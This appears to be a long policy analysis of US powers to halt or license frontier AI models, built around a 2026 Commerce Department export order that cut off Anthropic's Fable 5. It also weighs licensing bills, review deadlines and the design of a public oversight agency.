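Most people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department relied partly on the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an American company that shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in Texas is treated as having exported it to China.

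Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control:

- *The weights.* They are the technology itself, so export law fits them best. But a control on them would reach few people besides Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw.
- *The answers.* An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Most answers contain nothing of the kind, and Lutnick's letter was about the models.
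- *Access to the running model.* This covers every user, but it is the hardest to call an export.

In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau told companies that letting someone use software remotely, without sending them the software, was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. The bill suggests that Commerce lacked the power to control remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

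Commerce could argue that a model gradually leaks through its answers. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering a program from its object code, the version that computers run. That is also possible with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code.

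The order's worldwide reach was probably an unintended result of the legal power used to issue it. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted to address a safety problem and that export control was the only power immediately available. Export control can stop foreigners from using a model, but it was never designed to protect Americans from harm by other Americans.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

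Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from much of the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies, so a challenger's best argument is usually that Commerce went beyond its powers altogether. Legion argued this, and also that Fable's answers were informational materials, like books and films. US emergency sanctions law exempts such materials from control, and Section 4817 incorporates the same exemption.

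Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case once access returned. No judge decided whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could send the same letter to another developer. A government can also avoid a ruling by lifting an order when it thinks it might lose, although there is no evidence that happened here.

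### The request to OpenAI

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview.

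Officials gave no public legal basis for this, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The likely basis was Executive Order 14409, but that order gives nobody the power to approve a company's customers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders.

In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The request to OpenAI had much the same effect as an order but was harder to challenge. But Lutnick signed the Anthropic letter, which gave Legion something to challenge in court.

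### Other emergency powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that is often the first power people suggest, has no clear provision for ordering a company to stop offering a product, though officials might try to stretch its power to allocate services. The act lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work and answer questions about their industry, so officials could use it to get computing power or test results quickly. In 2023, the Biden administration used the act's power to collect information to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

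| Power | What it can compel | Use against a model already in service |
|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A licence before one company exports a stated item | Immediate, but legally doubtful for hosted models |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government contracts, and information | Useful for testing; no clear power to shut a model down |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An end to dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once the president declares an emergency | Could cut off named foreign users; exempts informational materials |
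| Executive Order 13873 | Limits on foreign adversaries' information technology in the US | Could apply to a Chinese model, but fits an American one badly |
| Court injunction | Whatever a judge orders the company to do | Can cover American users too, but someone has to sue and bring evidence |
| EU AI Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | A stated recall power, but only for the EU market |

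Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a model. This power comes closest to what the United States lacked in June. None of these powers can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a sound stop order needs

Anyone writing a proper American power should require six things:

1. *A stated threshold.* Officials should say in advance what kind of finding justifies a stop.
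2. *Tested evidence.* Someone other than the accuser and the developer should reproduce the problem, and check whether other models have it too.
3. *A remedy in proportion.* Officials should be able to order a company to block one technique, switch off some functions or limit access to verified customers before they resort to a shutdown.
4. *A deadline.* The order should lapse after a few days unless officials renew it with better evidence.
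5. *An appeal.* An independent body should be able to hear the company quickly, in secret if necessary.
6. *One official who signs.* The same person should answer for the evidence, the order and the decision to lift it.

To set the threshold for stopping a model, officials could start from a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a bypass of a model's safeguards by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. A government should not simply adopt this scale, because the companies would then be deciding when the government could stop them.

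An example with invented figures shows why the deadline is so important. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion, and keeping a model offline costs its users $20 million a day. Stopping the model is worthwhile on any day when running it would add more than a 0.2% chance of the attack, because 0.002 × $10 billion = $20 million. On the first evening, officials might honestly estimate the chance at 1% a day. The expected loss from leaving the model online would be $100 million a day, so they would be right to stop it. If two days of testing lowered the estimate to 0.01%, the expected loss would fall to $1 million a day. Each further day offline would then waste $19 million, so a stop that lasted 18 days instead of two would waste $304 million.

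Aviation law offers a good model for the appeal. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling by 19 June, 11 days before Commerce withdrew its order. The reviewers of an AI order would need security clearances and access to people who understand the models.

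The June order does badly against this list:

| Requirement | What happened in June | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | None published, though officials spoke of models at the level of Mythos | Failed |
| Tested evidence | Amazon's report; no published government test from before the order | Failed on the public record |
| Remedy in proportion | A worldwide shutdown over a technique that a new classifier could block | Failed |
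| Deadline | "Until further notice" | Failed |
| Appeal | No quick independent review; the only known lawsuit ended without a ruling | Failed |
| One official who signs | Lutnick signed the letter and announced its withdrawal | Passed |

The order was least proportionate for Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so cutting off the partners using it did nothing to fix the weakness in Fable 5. Suspicions about a few partners could have justified removing those partners. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for proportionate remedies run by a new review agency, and says the case for them holds even if the government was right about the danger.

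Lutnick's signature was still useful because it showed members of Congress whom to question. They asked him who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria. Finding someone to question would have been harder if the decision had come from several agencies at once, as the one on GPT-5.6 seems to have.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The order's defenders have a serious argument for acting quickly and disclosing little. Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people, and someone who could unlock the abilities of Mythos might attack many targets in a single night, while normal rule-making takes months. Publishing the technique would have given it to attackers, and explaining why the government suspected a Chinese-linked group might have exposed an intelligence source. A shutdown of a hosted model can also be reversed the next day, unlike a successful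 attack on a bank. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the problem.

The need for speed justifies acting before debating the decision, perhaps even on the evidence of one phone call and one report. It doesn't justify leaving the order open-ended, because that need had passed long before the eighteenth day. Officials also had good reason to keep the technique from the public, but little reason to keep their concerns from Anthropic, whose engineers had to fix the problem. They could have shared any classified details with staff who had clearances.

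Stopping the model quickly also hurt people who relied on it. More than a hundred technology executives complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. A British member of parliament said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. Those hospitals had even less say in the US government's decision than they would have had in one made by Anthropic.

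Secrecy may also discourage future warnings. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may share less about their vulnerabilities if doing so leads to a recall. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and some Amazon employees joked afterwards that their company had "snitched". Researchers will be more willing to report flaws if the likely result is a quick test and a repair.

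## Requiring a licence

When Lutnick told Anthropic in June that it needed a licence, members of Congress had to ask him what criteria he would use to restore access. A licensing system sets the criteria before anyone applies. It also requires the developer to convince an official before it acts, whereas under an emergency order the official has to find grounds for stopping something that has already begun.

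### The parts of a licensing system

Anyone designing a licence has eight things to decide:

- *What it covers.* A licence can cover a developer, a training run, a release or an export. A release licence does nothing about a model that only employees use.
- *The trigger.* Some fact that a company can measure has to tell it that it must apply.
- *The evidence.* Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a safety case, which is a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plants already need one. For a model it would cover the abilities the company expects, its security and its plans for testing.
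- *The decider.* This can be a minister, a specialist agency or a private body that the government has approved.
- *The deadline.* The law should state how long the decider has, and what happens if the time runs out.
- *The conditions.* An official might allow a release only to verified customers, or only with a particular safeguard switched on.
- *The appeal.* A refused applicant needs someone else to hear the case before the model is out of date.
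- *Revocation.* Withdrawing permission for a hosted model can take it offline. Once the weights are public, it achieves almost nothing.

Whether a scheme is really a licence depends most on what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under American drug law, a company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. This is a duty to notify, combined with a power to intervene. To sell the drug, the company has to wait for approval even if the agency is late, so only this second requirement is a licence in the strict sense.

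Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, would regulate the developer rather than the model. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he points out that a developer produces many models, and that a model's weights may one day change every hour and differ for every user. Nobody could then say which version an official had approved. But revoking a developer's licence could close the whole company, so officials would hesitate to do it, as the Swiss regulator did with Credit Suisse. If developers needed a licence covering security and management, plus separate permission for unusually dangerous models, officials could withdraw that permission without revoking the licence.

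### Where the idea came from

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away. In July *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and discussed licensing as a way to enforce the standards. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent body to license the developers of models such as GPT-4. Congress passed no licensing law. A 2024 Senate bill would have set up a review office and banned the deployment of risky models, but AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with a bill for federal testing that would inform later licensing procedures,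 according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI has since moved away from Altman's 2023 position. By June 2026 it was proposing an evaluator that could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

### What the current proposals would do

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues. It went to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how its duties grow with the size of the company:

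1. Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model.
2. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit.
3. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also retain an independent verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time.

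The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years. The bill would license only the verifiers, so none of these developers would need permission to train or release a model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

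This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not send another export letter on that ground, though it might cite a different ground, such as the danger of foreign spies. The 45-day limit would not have shortened June's 18-day shutdown. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them, a rule that is more likely to have helped.

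Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider remit than the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409. Gottheimer had complained that the order's purely voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His bill would make the review compulsory, but Mills mentions no power for the NSA to block a release. Without that power, a developer could still release a model that the NSA had found dangerous.

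An unsigned policy paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), starts with a hazard scale. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. The scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each AI model's safeguards matched its level.

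The paper's proposal is more lenient than the rules for the industries it uses as models. A commercial nuclear plant needs an operating licence to run, and a laboratory must register before it can hold anthrax. The paper adopts the scale and the examiners from these industries but includes no approval step. It also reserves its toughest consequences for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, where a contractor that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability and penalties.

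Amodei has moved closer to proposing a licence over the year. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In November, Amodei extended the idea to training. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that companies would have to assess risks whenever they began developing a model or wanted to use one internally. The government would block new models that reached certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

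Whether that amounts to a licence depends on how Congress words it. If a company has to stop at the threshold until an official confirms its safeguards, it needs a licence, even if the law calls it something else. If officials first have to prove that the safeguards fall short, the company can keep training while they collect the evidence. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is a reason to look closely at the wording. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He said it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

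| Proposal | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's approval for training runs | Submit a risk assessment and wait | Training cannot start | Licence |
| Commerce's June letter to Anthropic | Get an export licence | Foreign users stay cut off | Licence, for one company |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA full access before release | The release apparently goes ahead | Compulsory review |
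| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework and reports; the largest also retain a verifier | Training and release go ahead | Duties, with a power to stop |
| November hazard-scale paper | Match safeguards to the hazard level and admit examiners | Work apparently goes ahead | Duties, with inspection |
| Amodei's outline | Assess risks and accept outside testing | Depends on the wording | Power to block, possibly a licence |

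In September senators were also discussing a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Later that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). So the only licence an American frontier model has ever legally needed is still the one in Lutnick's letter.

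### Choosing the trigger

Computing power is the usual trigger for requiring a licence because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Belfield argues that people often discover what a model can do only after training it, which is late to start protecting it from theft. A computing threshold is also easy to check and exempts small developers.

A computing threshold becomes less effective as training gets more efficient. If a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by two thirds each year, a developer could reach it in a year with 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would not cover that model, because its threshold is *more than* 10²⁶. After two years the ability would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the threshold. The bill's summary describes a power to raise the threshold but not to lower it. Raising it would spare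 ordinary models as computers improve, but the computing power needed for any particular dangerous ability would be falling at the same time.

Tested capability is closer to what governments care about, but each company currently defines its thresholds in its own words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a procedure for turning the thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research into numerical minimums that an auditor could check. Under the November hazard scale, the government would choose the levels instead. Either would help, but once a high score means applying for a licence, a developer has a reason not to test thoroughly, so someone else has to run the tests that decide whether a licence is needed.

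A classified benchmark, like the one in the executive order, makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as groundwork for a mandatory system. But secrecy is a bigger problem in a mandatory system than in a voluntary one, because a court could hardly fine a company for exceeding a threshold it had no way of knowing. The law could avoid this problem by imposing the duty only once the NSA notifies the developer that its model exceeds the threshold.

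OpenAI has suggested something quite different. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each one. Deutscher reports that they singled out perplexity as an important measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Take a passage of *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

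perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a passage, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the passage better.

Developers can track this number while a model is still training, and it tends to fall smoothly as they use more data and computing power, so an official could see a model approaching a limit. But reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A developer close to the limit could do more of that training without crossing it. Scores also depend on the passage and on how a company splits words into tokens, so officials would have to choose a common text and measure the score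 per character to compare developers.

Perplexity may still be useful as an early warning, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who needs a licence. A more workable design would use planned computing power to decide who must notify the government before training, and independent tests to decide who must wait for permission. Officials would also need a way to apply these rules to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

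### Whether voluntary review is already a licence

Ball argued on 26 June that Executive Order 14409 had created an involuntary licensing system while claiming to create a voluntary one. In October Conner also called it "de facto" licensing. The Center for American Progress cited June's export controls as the reason and described the result as voluntary in name only.

The order's wording is against them, since section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licence and the order sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, not their other powers, and Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later.

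Events mostly support Ball and Conner. According to David Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and by that evening it had received a letter threatening criminal penalties. OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to. Neither company had refused to take part in a review, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did, but the risk of penalties gives companies a reason not to refuse.

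Ball wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. Fable 5 was back within a week, and GPT-5.6 was widely available on 9 July, almost a month before officials finished their framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The exemption for open-weight models would also be a strange gap in a real licensing law.

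Ball's other complaint, that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", has held up better. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered. A real licensing system would give applicants published criteria, a decision date, written reasons and a way to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the delay of licensing with almost none of these protections. So the claim is largely right about the power officials have over a few American companies, but calling the arrangement a licence makes it sound more orderly than it is.

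### Thirty days or ninety

The length of a review matters because models go out of date so fast. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days apart. A 30-day review would take up about 20% of that interval, and a 90-day review about 59%. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected to the 90 days in the leaked draft as "more than an entire product cycle", which is an overstatement for these two models. Losing more than half the interval would still hurt because, as Ball notes, a developer earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, before rivals catch up.

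The true delay is shorter if the review overlaps with work the company would do anyway. The table assumes that the last 20 days of the company's own checks can run alongside the official ones. It also estimates how many reviews an agency would have open at once if five developers each released a covered model every 153 days. This estimate is 5 × the length of the review in days ÷ 153.

| Length of review | Share of the 153 days | Extra delay after a 20-day overlap | Reviews open at once |
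|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20% | 10 days (7%) | 1.0 |
| 60 days | 39% | 40 days (26%) | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 59% | 70 days (46%) | 2.9 |

Moving from 30 days to 90 therefore makes the extra delay seven times as long, and the agency needs about three teams of testers instead of one. Some tests need the longer period, especially laboratory trials in biology. The law could have these start during training, on early versions of the model, and reserve the last 30 days for testing the finished safeguards.

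A licensing system also has to provide for an agency that misses its deadline. If the model is hosted, the release should probably go ahead, since officials can still stop it later and this default gives them a reason to decide on time. A developer that wants to publish its model's weights should have to wait for an answer, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

### Objections to a licence

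Large companies can shape a licence to suit themselves, and they can afford the lawyers to get one. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that even voluntary review could become a gatekeeping regime that "favors incumbents" (ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)). CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* raised a similar worry about arrangements that favour selected firms. A high threshold addresses part of this problem, because a start-up that cannot spend $1 billion on AI would escape most of the FRONTIER Act's duties. Few start-ups can pay for a frontier training run anyway. The leading companies would still have more influence over the rules than anyone else, but they already write their own, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more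 than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders in September to have the government set binding standards.

Stout also feared that a future administration would gain too much leverage over developers, and this part of the objection is harder to answer. The Pentagon has already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use, and an official who could also withhold the company's licence would have much more power in such a dispute. A licensing law should therefore list the only permitted grounds for refusal, which should not include a company's politics or its terms for military customers.

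A licence also does little about foreign models. American law cannot make a Chinese developer apply, and Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal systems, Mills reports, but criminals could still download them. Belfield proposes controlling the chips. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, so governments could refuse to supply developers that stay outside the system. That gives governments real power over future training runs, although this power weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation rather than wait for an international agreement.

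A licence could, however, cover American open-weight models, and it would do the most good there. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in regulation, including stronger safeguards for irreversible release, statutory access to models and a power to stop them. Researchers who rely on open models would lose something if an official refused one, but they would lose less if the official had to compare it with what people could already download and approve it when it added no significant danger.

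Delay can also hurt the people trying to fix software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. A 90-day wait could use up much of that period. The best response is to license in stages, so that hospitals and software maintainers get a model while the wider review continues. The government would then have to choose which defenders get access first, and it should publish its criteria, which neither Anthropic nor the White House did this year.

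In the United States, a licensing requirement must also comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms and the text it generates, but not its weights. They would still class a restriction as a prior restraint if it limited open release or access through an API, which lets other programs use a hosted model.

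An AI licence could still be lawful. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films, but it also explained that a lawful system would need a quick decision, a prompt court ruling, and a censor who has to go to court and prove the case. An AI licence with these features would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than one that let an agency delay its decision. Licensing a company's security or its training runs is probably safer still, because those rules concern what the company does rather than what it publishes.

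### Who answers after an official says yes

A licence would make a public official accountable for the decision to grant it. The official could not claim to have only given advice, as the NSA could after a voluntary review. But the company would have written the application and built the model, so it would know more about both than the official.

Aviation has worked this way for decades, and in June Anthropic proposed a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Two crashes then killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the agency. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Congress questioned the head of the FAA and tightened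 the law on approving aircraft. Boeing was still accountable for the plane and the FAA for its checks, but it was as hard as ever to work out which individuals were responsible.

A licensing law can make it easier to assign responsibility by setting out in advance who is accountable for what. The developer's officer would be accountable for the truth and completeness of the application, with criminal penalties for lying. The licensing official would be accountable for judging whether the evidence justified approval, and would give reasons in writing. Once licensed, the company would be accountable for keeping to the conditions and reporting anything that made the application out of date.

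The FRONTIER Act blurs one of these lines. It treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it leaves that assessment to a private verifier retained by the developer. How much danger to accept for a useful product is a political decision, and a verifier has no more right to make it than an RSO does. The most important thing a true licence would add is a decision by an official who answers to an elected government and so has the right to make it, at least on behalf of that country's citizens.

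Ball suggests a safe harbour from liability as one way to persuade developers to get certified. If the protection covered every kind of harm, certified companies would have less reason to look for dangers, which could undo some of the gain from licensing. A narrower version could cover only the risks that a company had disclosed and the examiners had tested, leaving the company fully liable for any it hid or failed to check.

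Licensing depends on officials who can understand the applications. Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience, which is one reason he would have private bodies do the auditing and the government license those bodies. Government salaries make it difficult to recruit people with that experience. Without them, an official can only approve what the company has written or refuse it out of caution, and either decision would be hard to defend afterwards.

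## Building a public oversight body and keeping it accountable

To issue licences or stop orders, or to conduct serious reviews, a government needs a permanent public body with a legal right to see the models and staff who understand them. The closest thing in the United States is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. By Rasser's count, it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, spends that much in about 12 days.

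### Choosing a home

The most important decision is where to house the body, because that determines who can give it orders. Leaving it in the Commerce Department would be quickest, since CAISI already has agreements with five developers and staff who know how to run the tests. But the Commerce Secretary can replace CAISI's director at any time, and its remit has shifted with the administration. The department also exists to promote American business, so a company that dislikes a finding can take its complaint to officials whose job is to support it.

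Intelligence agencies know a lot about foreign threats, and Executive Order 14409 let the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. However, several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

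In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) calls for a new agency with five members, which he argues would be more deliberative than one with a single head. In principle he would make it independent of the president, but he doubts that Congress still can, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected almost the whole idea of independent agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. A president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, serve fixed terms, yet President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

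The president does not control state offices. Under SB 53, developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. They also regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, which few other public bodies receive. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, but only the attorney general can sue. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks. That office will receive reports under the RAISE Act and publish its own annual report. Neither state can expect access to the NSA's information, and Congress could override both laws.

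The last option is an industry body under government supervision. The model is FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under rules approved by a federal agency and can fine or expel them. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the AI industry and the administration might soon agree on something similar. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. An industry body could pay well and hire quickly. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and no single firm can dominate it, whereas a frontier AI version would have perhaps half a dozen members, all of them powerful.

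For the United States, the best of these options seems to be a civilian agency created by statute and built on CAISI's staff, which the NSA would be legally required to help. The states should keep their reporting offices at least until that agency works, because a president can't close state offices.

### Mandate and powers

Congress has to set out the oversight body's powers in law, because an agency's authority must come from Congress (Mark and Scher, 2025). When officials stretch an old law instead, the result can be a dispute like the one over June's export order.

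The body needs the right to test models, including those that only employees use, to read company records, and to question staff it selects itself. It also needs regular updates between releases. ARI, for example, proposes that developers report confidentially every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and report any major change within four business days.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) focus on the process of developing and deploying a model, which they argue governments can constrain in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Checking this process has a practical advantage over judging the model, because an inspector can establish whether a company isolated its agents before a test even if nobody can predict what the agents will do. But a company can follow a good process and still build something dangerous, so the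 oversight body should also judge the model itself.

The definitions need as much care as the powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident could exclude a cyberattack that did no physical damage. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission, the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, has used guidelines to extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches. Issuing guidelines was quick, but a company could challenge them in court more easily than the act itself.

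### Staff, money and secrets

The British, European and NRC figures below date from 2025 unless the table gives another year.

| Body | Staff | Money | Legal right to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Roughly 30 | About $30 million in total since 2024 | None; developers agree to tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | None; developers agree to tests |
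| EU AI Office | More than 125, many of whom work on other things | €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 | Can demand information and evaluate models |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | About $944 million a year | Can inspect any plant it licenses |

An AI body would need fewer people than the NRC's 2,800, because the NRC inspects more than 90 power reactors and many other users of nuclear material, while only a few companies build frontier models. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much revenue in under eight hours, by Benjamin Todd's count.

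Federal pay limits are a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000, and a good AI researcher can earn several times that at a developer. If the agency could spend $400,000 a year, including benefits, on each of 100 specialists, the total would be $40 million, less than half of the $84 million. Congress would not have to find a vast amount of money, but it would have to relax the pay rules, much as it did in 2022 for the office that runs federal semiconductor subsidies.

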